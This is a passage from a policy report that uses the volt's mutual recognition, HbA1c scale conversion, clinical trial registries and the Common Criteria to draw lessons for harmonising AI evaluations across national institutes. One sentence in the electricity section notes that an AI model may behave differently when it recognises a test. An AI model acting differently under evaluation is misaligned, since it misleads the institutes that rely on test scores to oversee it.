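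Each institute also publishes a list of the measurements it can make and how accurately. Other institutes review these claims, partly by checking them against the comparisons. An institute with a large unexplained deviation must either remove that measurement from its list or state a larger uncertainty for it, but it doesn't have to adopt anyone else's equipment or procedure. The signatories then accept one another's certificates. NSAI's *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)* explains that this gives governments a technical basis for wider agreements on trade and regulation.

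By 2016 the institutes had registered almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 published capabilities, and *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (Working Group on the CIPM MRA Review, 2016) noted that maintaining them took significant resources. The arrangement covered 258 institutes by January 2021 (BIPM, *Revised CIPM MRA documents*, 2021). Mutual recognition did not prevent changes to the units, which were corrected in 2019, twenty years after the arrangement was signed.

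### Comparing two AI scores in the same way

In the 2024 pilot, the British institute scored Llama-3.1 405B at 94.8 ± 0.6 on a maths benchmark, and the American institute scored it at 96.4 ± 0.5. Measurement laboratories would check whether two such results agree by calculating

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the results and U₁ and U₂ are their uncertainties at the 95% level. If E is above 1, the gap is larger than the stated uncertainties can comfortably explain.

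The answer depends on what "±" means. If the figures are already 95% uncertainties, E is 1.6 / √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 2.05, and the institutes clearly disagree. If they are standard errors, each must be doubled to give a 95% uncertainty, and E is 1.6 / √(1.2² + 1.0²), or about 1.02, which is borderline. The institutes did not state which they used. Standard errors are more likely, given the number of questions, but readers shouldn't have to work that out.

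The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent, but here they are not, because both institutes used the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions would have raised both scores. The British run missed about 69 questions and the American run about 48. Suppose 40 of the missed questions were the same in both runs. Then 29 questions were answered correctly only in the American run and 8 only in the British run. The gap of 21 questions would have a standard error of about 6, so E would be about 1.7 and the disagreement would be clear. The institutes could replace the assumed 40 with the real number by comparing their logs question by question.

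An electrical laboratory's uncertainty also covers more than an AI institute's usually does, because it allows for errors from equipment and procedure, such as a contaminated solution or a mistake in weighing. The "±" on the AI scores seems to cover only chance in which questions are on the test. It leaves out the effects of the prompt, the token limit and the software that reads the answers, although the last two distorted Singapore's first score by far more than the "±". To use the metrologists' method properly, AI institutes would first have to estimate how much their own choices change a score.

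### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

Because a volt is the same from one year to the next, laboratories could check their standards for drift by repeating old measurements. In 1931, scientists repeated silver measurements from 1912 and found that the American volt had moved by no more than 10 ppm. AI institutes can also repeat an old test on a model whose weights they hold, and those weights are more stable than a Weston cell because a file doesn't drift or get damaged in transit. But a company can update or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. Old tests also become less useful as models improve, so the institutes would have to keep comparing their methods on new models and tests.

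When the volt changed, every reading changed in the same proportion, so a single factor could convert them all. AI scores can't be converted this way because a change of prompt or settings can affect one model and not another. A conversion that works for today's models may therefore fail for the next one. Electrical scientists could also use Ohm's law to see that their three recipes were inconsistent, but no comparable law connects a model's scores on different hacking tests.

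A cell also gives the same voltage whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Developers can also train a model on published test questions. In either case, the institutes could agree on a score, with small uncertainties, and all be wrong about what the model will do in ordinary use.

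## HbA1c: national scales for one blood test

Most people never noticed when national laboratories corrected the volt. The HbA1c blood test is harder to change because patients follow their own results and doctors base treatment on them. It measures how much of a person's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, has glucose attached at one place. Glucose attaches gradually, so the result reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months, according to Patient's *HbA1c converter* (2026). Doctors use it to diagnose diabetes and to judge whether treatment is working.

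### One sample, three results

In the early 1990s, a patient's HbA1c result depended heavily on which laboratory did the test. In one Swedish county, results for the same blood sample differed by up to about two percentage points. Countries dealt with this separately. An American committee began work in 1993, and by 1996 the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP) had standardised the test in the United States, according to *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)* (2022). Japan also began work in 1993, as Kashiwagi, Kasuga and colleagues (2012) recount in *International clinical harmonization of glycated hemoglobin in Japan*. Sweden agreed on a national scale in January 1997.

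The United States, Japan and Sweden each chose a form of chromatography, a technique that separates the components of a sample, and had their laboratories adjust results to match it. But the three methods counted different amounts of other substances as HbA1c, so a sample that measured 7.0% in the United States measured about 6.6% in Japan and 6.1% in Sweden.

The Swedes knew that an international group had been working on a common reference method since 1995, but nobody could yet tell them what values it would give, so they adopted their own scale for the time being. Waiting would have left Swedish patients with results that depended on where they lived.

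### Why the American scale was hard to leave

The American scale came from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), whose main results appeared in 1993. The trial compared intensive with conventional insulin treatment in 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes, and linked higher HbA1c to more damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Doctors then had a target of 7% and a reason to change treatment above 8%.

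The NGSP used the trial's own laboratory method to assign values to blood samples, and other laboratories and manufacturers used those samples to adjust their tests. A doctor could then compare a patient's result directly with results from the trial. Percentages on the trial's scale came into use among doctors and patients, in guidelines and on laboratory machines.

However, the trial's method was not very specific. Florkowski, Crooke and Reed (2013) note in *Implementation of the HbA1c IFCC unit* that true HbA1c may account for only 60–70% of what the method measured. The rest included haemoglobin with glucose attached at other sites, fetal haemoglobin, and haemoglobin with urea attached.

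The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) developed a method that measures HbA1c alone, using purified samples as its standard. It was too slow and expensive for testing patients' samples, so manufacturers used it to calibrate their routine tests. Its results were 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower than those on the American scale, so 7% on the American scale was 5.3% on the IFCC scale.

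Some IFCC members wanted laboratories to report the lower percentages, as Tucker (2007) reported in *Hemoglobin A1c May Become Moot*. Most came to think that this would cause too much confusion, and some evidence suggested it could harm patients. Ragnar Hanas, a Swedish doctor, had followed 49 children and adolescents whose clinic changed scales twice. Their blood sugar control improved by about 0.5 percentage points after the numbers went up in 1992, then worsened by the same amount after the numbers went down in 1997. It stayed worse for two to three years despite efforts to educate families. A family used to worrying about 8% might well relax on seeing 7%, but the group was small and the study had no comparison group, so other changes in care may have contributed.

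### The conversion

The IFCC avoided this problem by changing the unit to millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin (mmol/mol). A result of 48 means that 48 of every 1,000 haemoglobin molecules are HbA1c, and people are unlikely to mistake it for a percentage on the old scale.

Laboratories worked out how the scales were related by measuring the same blood samples with each method. The relation was close to a straight line:

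US percentage = 0.0915 × IFCC value + 2.15

An IFCC value of 48 gives 0.0915 × 48 + 2.15 = 6.54, or 6.5%, the usual cut-off for diagnosing diabetes. NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* gives the formulas for all three national scales.

| Scale | Percentage for an IFCC value of x | Result when x = 53 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.09148x + 2.152 | 7.0% |
| Japan | 0.09274x + 1.724 | 6.6% |
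| Sweden | 0.09890x + 0.884 | 6.1% |

The constant at the end of each formula reflects the other substances that the national methods counted. The American formula gives about 2.2% for blood with no HbA1c. The conversion therefore assumes that patients have fairly similar amounts of these substances. For someone with kidney failure, whose haemoglobin may have a lot of urea attached, the trial's original method could read higher than the formula predicts.

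Even an exact formula can cause trouble at a threshold. Values of 47 and 48 mmol/mol both round to 6.5%, so a patient at 47 would meet a cut-off written as 6.5% but not one written as 48 mmol/mol. Doctors can manage this because they normally repeat the test before diagnosing someone who has no symptoms.

### Two numbers on every report

In May 2007, the IFCC and three diabetes organisations agreed that laboratories everywhere should report both the IFCC value and the American percentage. Laboratories would also report an estimate of average blood glucose if a study then under way showed that the estimate was reliable enough. Clinical guidelines would state their targets in all three forms (Haigh, 2007).

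Britain began reporting results in both mmol/mol and percentages in June 2009 and planned to drop percentages after 31 May 2011, according to *HbA1c changes* (2009). It later extended the overlap by four months. Reporting both numbers let people keep reading the one they knew. About 18 months after the overlap ended, a diabetes nurse described colleagues who still converted results back to percentages and speakers who used only percentages (Bannister, in *The use of mmol/mol is here to stay*).

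New Zealand's laboratories had a similar two-year overlap from August 2009. When the overlap ended, some people still said they hadn't heard of the plan, and many general practices' software couldn't process the new units. After what Florkowski and colleagues call a "protracted and acrimonious exchange of correspondence", the authorities delayed the final switch by two months, to October 2011.

New Zealand also began using HbA1c for diagnosis on the same day, but with a cut-off of 50 mmol/mol instead of 48. The round number was easier to remember, and the higher cut-off would give fewer false diagnoses. The New Zealand paper acknowledged that this cut-off might miss up to 30% of the people a glucose tolerance test would identify, though doctors would still advise and retest them.

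Australia planned to report both units for two years from July 2011, according to *Change of HbA1c reporting to the new SI units*. The United States kept percentages. The NGSP acknowledged that, despite the official consensus, each country was deciding for itself and the world would "again be reporting different numbers". The conversion formula let American doctors use the better reference method while keeping their scale.

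### Japan's switch in 2012

Japan moved to the American scale as Britain and New Zealand were leaving it. Japan's diabetes society worried that foreign researchers would distrust or ignore Japanese findings, and that Japanese doctors would misread foreign ones. These reasons appear in a press release included in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *ヘモグロビン A1c 測定値の国際標準化に係る対応について* (2012).

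Japanese researchers began adding 0.4 to their results in publications in July 2010. In October 2011 the American network certified Japan's reference laboratory, which could keep its existing method and reference materials. The official conversion became

US percentage = 1.02 × Japanese percentage + 0.25

Japan's old diagnostic cut-off of 6.1% converts to 6.47% on the new scale, which rounds to 6.5%. Clinics changed scales on 1 April 2012 and showed both values for a time.

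National health checks kept the old scale for another year because insurers' computer systems could not accept anything else. A contractor that submitted results only on the new American scale would not get paid. Some laboratory systems had room for only five characters in a test's name, so "HbA1c" continued to mean the old scale and "A1C" meant the new one. Manufacturers had to supply warning labels for machines they could not update.

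These precautions mattered because the two Japanese scales gave similar values. A result of 6.2% indicated diabetes on the old scale but only possible diabetes on the new one. The PMDA, Japan's regulator of medicines and medical devices, warned that mixing up the scales could lead to wrong diagnoses or treatment.

In June 2013 the society surveyed 233 medical facilities with diabetes specialists and three large private laboratories. In *Survey of the HbA1c (NGSP) Values*, Murakami, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2015) reported that 99.7% of the medical facilities used the new scale and that the transition had been smooth. The society was assessing its own reform, and specialists were probably better prepared than ordinary clinics. Still, Japan had changed a national scale after almost two decades of use, when diagnoses, treatment targets and insurance records all depended on it. This is good evidence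 against the idea that scoping is the main opportunity to align methods.

### Did the new numbers harm patients?

The best evidence comes from Britain, where Rigby, Atkin and colleagues (2013) examined 44,721 results from 13,197 people with diabetes in *Glycemic Control in the 12 Months following a Change to SI Hemoglobin*. The results covered the year before laboratories stopped reporting percentages and the year after. The median HbA1c was 7.5% in both years. Among patients with a result above 8%, the median later fell by 0.2 percentage points, whichever unit the laboratory had used for the first result.

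The finding is reassuring about the final step, but laboratories had already been reporting both units during the first year, so the study could not detect harm from introducing the new one. The median could also have stayed stable despite mistakes with individual patients. The results may differ from Hanas's because of the unit. The Swedish families saw a lower percentage that looked like better control, while British patients saw a number of a completely different size.

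### When a formula is not enough

Diabetes researchers also tried to convert HbA1c into average blood glucose, which is a different quantity. The study awaited in the 2007 agreement took about 2,700 glucose readings from each of 507 people. Its formula converts an HbA1c of 7% into an average of 154 milligrams per decilitre. For about 90% of people, the true average was within 15% of the formula's estimate. For someone at 7%, that means an average of roughly 131 to 177, the range the formula gives for HbA1c results from 6.2% to 7.8%.

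American organisations recommended reporting the estimate anyway. Britain and New Zealand left it off laboratory reports, and a later international statement omitted it. More precise laboratory work would not remove all the scatter, because people with the same average glucose can have different amounts of HbA1c.

Two AI test protocols may be more like HbA1c and glucose than like two HbA1c scales. Suppose Model X solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks without tools, and Model Y solves 50%. With tools, X solves 70% and Y solves 60%, because X is better at using them. No formula that always converts higher scores to higher scores can fit both models' results.

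The 2026 tests by Singapore and South Korea suggest that even small differences in protocol can make a simple conversion unreliable. On Singapore's tasks, Korea's success rate for Model B was 60% of Singapore's, while on Korea's tasks it was 87%. A conversion factor calculated from the first set would have been badly wrong on the second, though each rate came from only about 60 runs. More encouragingly, the institutes ranked the three models in the same order on each set of tasks.

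### What a converter for AI thresholds would need

A rough formula could still be useful if governments knew how wrong it might be. Suppose two institutes have tested the same group of models and found that

score on test B = 1.2 × score on test A + 10

with errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. A threshold of 60 on test B corresponds to about 42 on test A. A model that scores 45 on A has a predicted score of 64 on B, but about a 21% chance of actually falling below 60. A model that scores 55 has a predicted score of 76 and almost no chance of falling below it. The institutes could use the formula for most models and run both tests on those that score between about 33 and 50 on A, where the prediction is within two standard deviations of the threshold.

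This formula would fail for very capable models. A score of 80 on A would convert to 106 on B, which is impossible if the maximum is 100. The institutes would need a curve that levels off, or harder tasks.

Institutes would also have to keep checking the formula. HbA1c laboratories can do this with fresh blood from the kind of patients doctors test. Institutes could use open-weight models as their shared samples, but an old open model may respond to tools or extra attempts quite differently from a new commercial one. Clinical chemists have a similar problem with processed blood, and call a reference sample "commutable" if it behaves like patients' samples in every method. To meet that standard, institutes would need shared access to some of the newest models.

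Permanent organisations also maintain the link for HbA1c. Manufacturers calibrate their methods to the IFCC standard through 15 reference laboratories, according to *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals*. A European comparison of 2,166 laboratories found little overall bias, but results still varied between laboratories.

The Network's ten members could fairly easily copy one feature of this system by linking each national test to a common reference protocol. That would require only ten formulas, compared with 45 if every pair of members needed its own. The protocol could work even if it were too slow and expensive for routine use, as the IFCC's is, because institutes would run it only on the shared models. But it would have to measure the same ability as the national tests, with similar tools and elicitation, or the ten formulas would be no more reliable than the one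 for average glucose.

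## Clinical trial registries: one minimum data set, many databases

A clinical trial registry is a public database where researchers describe a medical study before they know its results. Registries are meant to prevent two abuses. A company or university may never publish a trial that went badly, so doctors see only the favourable ones. Researchers may also publish a trial but change its primary outcome, the measure they chose beforehand to judge whether the treatment works.

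Switching a trial's primary outcome after seeing the results can make a useless drug look good. Suppose researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researchers present that one as their primary outcome, readers will think the drug passed its main test. Anyone who looks up the registered plan can see that the researchers originally chose a different one.

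The HbA1c laboratories had used their national scales for years before they linked them, but many countries opened their trial registries after an international group had agreed on what a registry should record. The registries are therefore a good test of how much an early agreement achieves.

### The editors' rule and the 20 items

Researchers and patient groups had called for registries since the 1980s, but efforts in the 1990s were scattered and voluntary, according to the blog post *Clinical Trial Registration: Past, Present, and Future*. In 2000 the US National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov, under a 1997 law that covered drug trials for serious or life-threatening conditions. Britain's ISRCTN registry dates from about the same time. The campaign for registration then gained the momentum it had lacked, because of a public scandal over suppressed evidence that the antidepressant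 paroxetine could harm young people.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose 11 member journals included *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that these journals would consider only registered trials for publication. Trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to register before the first patient joined. Older trials had until 13 September 2005. Researchers could use any registry that was free to search, open to everyone, run by a non-profit organisation and able to check its data. ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* named ClinicalTrials.gov as the only registry the editors knew of that met these requirements.

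The editors first wrote their own list of required information. By May 2005 an advisory group of the World Health Organization (WHO) had settled on 20 items, and the editors adopted them, as De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) explained in *Update on Trials Registration*. The items include the sponsor, the funder, the condition, the treatment, the target number of patients, the recruitment status, and the primary outcome and when researchers will measure it. Trials already registered under the editors' older list did not have to register again. The WHO replaced one item in February 2006 and has since enlarged the set to 24, with additions such as the trial's completion date.

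By then, ClinicalTrials.gov had been in use for five years and held more than 13,000 records. It could adapt fairly easily because it already had optional fields for some of what the editors wanted. Countries that opened registries later could include the 20 items from the start.

### What the deadline did

*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that total registrations rose by 73% in under five months, a period that included the September deadline.

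| Registered at ClinicalTrials.gov | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All studies, including observational ones | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Trials from US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Trials from companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Trials from universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

The agreement on 20 items can't explain this increase by itself. Researchers had been able to use ClinicalTrials.gov since 2000, but most had ignored it. Registrations jumped in the weeks around 13 September, when unregistered trials would become ineligible for publication in the editors' journals.

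The figures also help separate the editors' influence from that of American law. The law required companies to register only trials run under an investigational-new-drug application, a request to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a drug on people. Registered company studies of this kind rose from 2,010 to 3,516, while those the law did not cover rose about eighteenfold, from 77 to 1,348. More than half of the universities and other non-commercial organisations on the registry in October were outside the United States.

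Registrations on a Japanese registry peaked in the same month. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports 112 registrations in September 2005, then fewer than 40 a month until May 2008. The drop suggests much of the September rush was a backlog of older trials, so the 73% increase overstates the lasting effect.

The US Congress was also considering a broader registration law, and newspapers were criticising drug companies for hiding data. These pressures would probably have led some companies to register more trials anyway, but neither had a deadline in September.

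The editors had less success improving what people wrote in the fields. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 trials had a phrase such as "investigational drug" where the drug's name should have been. The editors complained publicly about such entries that month, and by October only one of Merck's 184 trials had one. But companies left the primary outcome blank in 24% of the trials they registered between May and October. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials, but Novartis did so for only 8 of 239. When Zarin and colleagues examined 657 entries from the ten largest drug companies, only 31% gave both a specific measure and a time.

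The editors had warned that they would treat a registration with missing fields as inadequate. But ClinicalTrials.gov let companies leave the primary outcome blank, and the editors did not always check. *Prevalence of clinical trial status discrepancies* (Fleminger and Goldacre, 2018) cites a later study of 152 trials from the editors' journals. About a third of them had no primary outcome in the registry.

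Researchers therefore knew from the agreed list what to record, and many registered because the editors threatened to refuse unregistered trials. Without a common list, the editors' demand would probably still have produced a rush of records, but the records would have had less in common. Many trials would probably have stayed unregistered, as they had since 2000, if the WHO had published its list without the editors' threat.

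Compliance has improved a lot but is still incomplete. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimated from 19 studies that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* found that 91% of the 473 trials a Swiss ethics committee approved between 2016 and 2020 were registered, but only 69% before the first patient enrolled. Companies registered 86% of their trials on time, compared with 62% for trials sponsored by academic and other investigators. Late registration still makes a trial's existence public, but it protects less well against researchers changing the outcome they planned to measure.

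### One trial, two different records

The common list lets researchers search many registries at once. The WHO's search platform collects records from 17 primary registries and ClinicalTrials.gov. *Clinical trial characteristics and intervention profiles for mild cognitive impairment*, for example, used the platform to find 2,609 trials from 18 registries.

However, the same field can hold different information in different registries. This matters because a trial that runs in several countries often has to be in more than one registry. In *Reliability of Trial Information Across Registries for Trials With Multiple Registrations*, Speich, Gloy and colleagues (2021) began with 360 trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Britain, Germany and Canada had approved in 2012. They found 197 of them in two or three registries and compared the entries.

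| Information | In the original 20 items? | Trials with matching information in every registry |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Yes | 90% |
| Primary outcome | Yes | 78% |
| Target number of patients | Yes | 63% |
| Trial status | Yes, as recruitment status | 46% |
| Date the first patient enrolled | Yes, as an expected date | 2% (75% within 30 days) |
| Whether results are in the registry | No | 62% |

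The primary outcomes might have matched in another 9% of trials, but at least one registry lacked a detail such as the time of measurement. In 13% the outcomes differed. A reader checking whether the researchers had changed their outcome could then get a different answer from each registry.

The comparison of enrolment dates covers only 57 trials, because the European registry did not publish that date. ClinicalTrials.gov had no separate field for the funder. The funder and the expected start of enrolment were both among the original 20 items on the common list, so even the largest registries had not fully adopted it.

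Fleminger and Goldacre compared many more trials, but only on completion status. Of 10,492 trials in both ClinicalTrials.gov and the EU Clinical Trials Register, 16.2% were listed as complete in one and ongoing in the other. In nine out of ten of these cases, the European entry listed the trial as ongoing.

This 16.2% is not directly comparable with the 54% disagreement on status that Speich and colleagues found. Fleminger and Goldacre counted trials that had stopped early as complete, while Speich and colleagues put them in a separate category. The larger sample also included many trials that were still running, whose recorded status had not yet had time to go out of date. Its figures imply that 7,498 trials were complete in at least one registry, and that the two registries disagreed about 1,698 of those, or 23%.

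Registries often disagree even when each is fairly accurate. If sponsors update each of two registries for 80% of finished trials, and their omissions are independent, one registry will be right and the other wrong for 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of those trials.

The registries are hard to compare partly because they organise the same information differently. The EU register has a separate entry for each member state, so a trial in France, Belgium and Germany has three statuses and no overall one. ClinicalTrials.gov has one status per trial and uses its own terms, such as "Active, not recruiting". To compare the two, Fleminger and Goldacre had to build a small converter, which treated a European trial as complete only if either every country's entry showed that it had ended or the register held its results.

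Researchers also struggle to tell when two records describe the same trial. Zarin, Ide and colleagues (2007) had already warned about accidental duplicates in *Issues in the registration of clinical trials*. The original 20 items included a field for a trial's other identification numbers, which could have solved the problem. But *Accounting for cross-registration in monitoring responsible research in clinical trials* found 625 trials at German university hospitals that were probably also in the EU register, and only 17% had the matching number in both places.

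Staff at five registries told Speich and colleagues that entries were inconsistent mainly because sponsors failed to update them. They saw different laws as the main obstacle to harmonising the registries themselves. One said that "each region's legal requirements take priority and can't easily be changed".

### Results came later, under separate laws

The 20 items described a trial's plan and progress, not its findings. A 2007 US law made reporting results compulsory for many trials, and the United States added a results database to ClinicalTrials.gov in 2008 (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2011, *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*). The European Commission issued its own guideline in 2012, which requires sponsors to report results within 12 months of a trial's completion, according to *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*.

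The two systems cover different trials and have separate data-entry software. Trials of surgery or medical devices fall outside the European rules, as *Clinical trial results disclosure on ClinicalTrials.gov and EudraCT* explains. A company that tests a drug on both continents may have to enter the same results twice. In Speich and colleagues' sample, 142 trials had results in at least one registry, but only 47% of those had results in every registry where they appeared.

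Results also appear at different times on different registries. *Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports* found that, in a small sample of cancer trials, the median delay between completing the main data and publishing results was 2.9 years on ClinicalTrials.gov and 5.4 years on the EU register. *Clinical trials in depression* merged 8,853 trials from the two registries, but could extract the number and sex of participants only from ClinicalTrials.gov.

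Europe's newest trial registry has made results harder to combine. The older EU register offered results as structured data, which software could read directly. Since 2022 the EU has been moving trials to its Clinical Trials Information System. Herold (2025), in *Aggregating and analysing clinical trials data from multiple public registers*, reports that neither this system nor Britain's ISRCTN will offer structured results in the foreseeable future.

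Herold, of the European Medicines Agency, has written a free program that downloads records from four registries and translates them as needed. It must read more than 20 fields to work out when each trial started and whether it is still recruiting. No registry has a standard vocabulary for outcomes, so one sponsor may write "death from any cause" and another "overall survival" for much the same thing. The program does not change the registries themselves, and Herold suggests that creating a single data model would be a task for an international harmonisation organisation.

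The registries have made smaller improvements. Their staff meet through the WHO, and several registries now send sponsors reminders to update their records. Since 2017 sponsors have had to include the full trial protocol when they report results on ClinicalTrials.gov. A protocol lets readers check the original outcome, even when two registries summarise it differently.

### Did results diverge because agreement came late?

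The fields agreed in 2005 did not all stay consistent, which complicates the scoping argument. Trial status was in the original set, yet it matched in only 46% of trials, about the same as the 47% for the availability of results, which was added later. The sponsor's name matched in 90%. A sponsor rarely changes during a trial, while the trial's status has to change at least once. How often someone must update a field seems to matter more for consistency than when the registries agreed to include it.

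Results may also be harder to standardise than plans, regardless of when registries agree on a standard. If a trial starts with 200 patients, ten drop out and 95 of the rest recover, the recovery rate is 47.5% of those who started or 50% of those who finished. Both figures are correct, so a registry has to specify which one to report.

Comparisons within the United States support this explanation, because differences between American and European law can't have caused the disagreements there. *ClinicalTrials.gov and Drugs@FDA* compared entries for 100 drug trials with the FDA's own reviews of the same trials. Of 137 primary outcomes, 95% had matching definitions but only 78% had matching results, though most of the differences were below 10%. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* checked 94 trials against journal articles. The treatment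 matched in 88% of trials and the main result in 74%. The count of serious side effects matched in only 44%, and in another 30% the researchers couldn't compare the counts.

Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation. American, European and Japanese drug regulators had already agreed in 1995 on how companies should structure the full reports of their trials. That agreement covered long documents for experts rather than database fields, but it shows that regulators could agree on how to present results. The United States and the EU could have built on it together, but they set up separate systems several years apart.

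The registries can't show how much of the divergence came from late agreement, because results were added later, were harder to standardise and came under separate laws. They do show that an early common list can be useful even when it is short and imperfectly followed, and that it has to specify who will keep each entry up to date.

### A common record for AI tests

Evaluation bodies could agree on a similar minimum record without agreeing on a test. It might contain the model and its version, the decision the test will inform, the construct being measured, the number of attempts, the rule for combining them and the threshold for concern. An evaluator would fill it in before testing. Nearly all of these entries would stay the same afterwards, so they should rarely need updating, like a trial's sponsor and unlike its status.

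Such a record could leave out the test questions themselves, which the bodies have good reason to keep secret in biological and cyber tests. Drug companies had objected to registration, arguing that it would reveal their research plans to competitors. ICMJE replied that greater public trust would make up for this disadvantage.

The harder part would be getting evaluators to use it. An evaluator loses nothing by ignoring the Network's advice on preregistration or the public repository planned under the Paris declaration. The journal editors could refuse to publish unregistered trials, and researchers cared a great deal about being published. A government could have similar power if it accepted only preregistered tests as evidence when deciding whether a developer has met its legal duties.

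## Common Criteria: merging national schemes for testing computer security

In the 1980s and 1990s, several governments evaluated the security of commercial computer products, much as national bodies now evaluate commercial AI models. The United States, Canada and a group of European countries each had their own criteria. They later merged these into the Common Criteria and agreed to accept one another's certificates. The American scheme had been running for about a decade when the merger began, which counts against the idea that scoping is the main time to align. But in 2014 the governments narrowed the range of certificates they would accept from one another.

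### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense wanted computers that people with different security clearances could safely share. It first paid contractors to build them, then decided in the late 1970s to write criteria for commercial products, as Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. An evaluation centre opened at the NSA in 1981 and published the criteria in August 1983, which people called the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. A revised version became a Defense Department standard in 1985.

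A product could earn one of six ratings, which were, from lowest to highest, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Each rating required a set of security functions and a degree of assurance, meaning confidence that the functions worked. A C2 system let users decide who could open their files. A B1 system also labeled information by classification and stopped programs from copying secret data into files that people without clearance could read. An A1 system had the same functions as a B3 system, but its makers had to verify its design with formal mathematical methods.

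The ratings left evaluators a lot to interpret, even though they looked precise. A 1982 draft of the criteria gave real products as examples of each class, but the final version had no examples. The draft listed IBM's RACF as a likely C2 product, but RACF received only C1 in 1984, apparently because new files could contain remnants of deleted ones. Companies and evaluators debated the criteria in an online forum, where a 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The forum had more than 2,500 entries by 2000.

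Lipner's figures show 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions, and 60 were at C2 or B1. The centre had expected companies to move up to the stronger classes, but few customers wanted products at those levels. In 1990, Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation of a major company's product. Demand for C2 came partly from a 1987 policy that required it for government computers handling national security information. Replacing the Orange Book would therefore mean changing official rules as well as a test method.

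### Europe separates functions from assurance

The American centre evaluated only American companies' products, so other governments set up their own schemes. Germany and Britain published criteria in 1989. Within about a year they were working with France and the Netherlands on the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which came out in 1991. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) described this first merger as "remarkably easily attained".

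ITSEC evaluators rated functions and assurance separately. In the 1990 draft, F1 to F5 roughly matched the functions of Orange Book classes C1 to B3, while F6 to F10 covered subjects such as availability and network security. Assurance levels ran from basic testing at E1 to formal mathematical models at E6. A product could have any one of F1 to F5, any combination of F6 to F10 and any of the six assurance levels. That allowed 5 × 2⁵ × 6 = 960 results in principle, compared with six in the Orange Book. Canada published criteria in early 1993 that drew on both ITSEC and the Orange Book.

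The Orange Book's short list showed buyers what to ask for and gave companies a clear target. But a company that offered extra protection got no credit for it, and the list was hard to extend. In 1991 none of the computers with an American rating had been evaluated with network software, although many would be connected to networks. New functions were easier to add to the European system, but buyers had to understand many more combinations and might choose a poor one.

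An Orange Book rating was fairly easy to convert into European terms. C2, for example, corresponded roughly to F2 and E2. Conversion in the other direction could lose information. A product with F2 functions and E4 assurance would have enough assurance for B2 but not the required functions, so its Orange Book rating could be no higher than C2. A buyer who saw only the converted rating would not know about the extra assurance.

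### How the criteria merged

American companies had a lot to lose from separate schemes, because they earned much of their revenue abroad. They didn't want to pay for several evaluations of the same product, wait for the results, or show their designs to foreign evaluators. By the 1990s, according to Lipner, companies were going through evaluation in both the United States and Europe.

The American government first tried to combine foreign ideas with the Orange Book in its own draft, the Federal Criteria, according to the US scheme's *CC Documentation*. NIST and the NSA then announced that they would work with the Canadians and Europeans instead. The joint editorial board had two Americans and one member each from Britain, Canada, France and Germany, according to the *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings*.

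The project began in June 1993 and produced version 1.0 in January 1996. Evaluators tried it on real products, and the editors revised it extensively before releasing version 2.0 in 1998. It became an ISO standard in 1999.

The Common Criteria separate security functions from assurance, as ITSEC did. A company writes a security target, which lists what its product is meant to do. The target often follows a protection profile, a set of security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. A laboratory then checks the company's claims at one of seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At a higher level, the laboratory examines the product more thoroughly, but the product doesn't necessarily have more security functions.

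| Scheme | Rough equivalent of C2's functions | Rough equivalent of C2's assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | C2 | C2 |
| ITSEC, 1990 draft | F2 | E2 |
| Common Criteria | A protection profile that lists the same functions | EAL3 |

The governments did not need to convert the old ratings. The American programme stopped accepting products for Orange Book evaluation but let evaluations already under way continue, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (V4)*. SOG-IS (2010), the agreement through which European governments recognised one another's certificates, still had a certificate format for ITSEC almost two decades after ITSEC came out. Keeping the old ratings caused little difficulty. Companies replace software every few years and a rating applies to one version, so evaluation bodies had few old results worth carrying over.

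### What the governments agreed to accept

In 1998 the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed to recognise one another's certificates. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), which covered 13 countries, replaced that agreement in May 2000. CCRA's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000) lists ending duplicate evaluations among its aims. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them.

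Governments recognized each other's certificates up to EAL4. A government could refuse a certificate if accepting it would break its own laws, or if the product would protect classified information. The arrangement was not legally binding.

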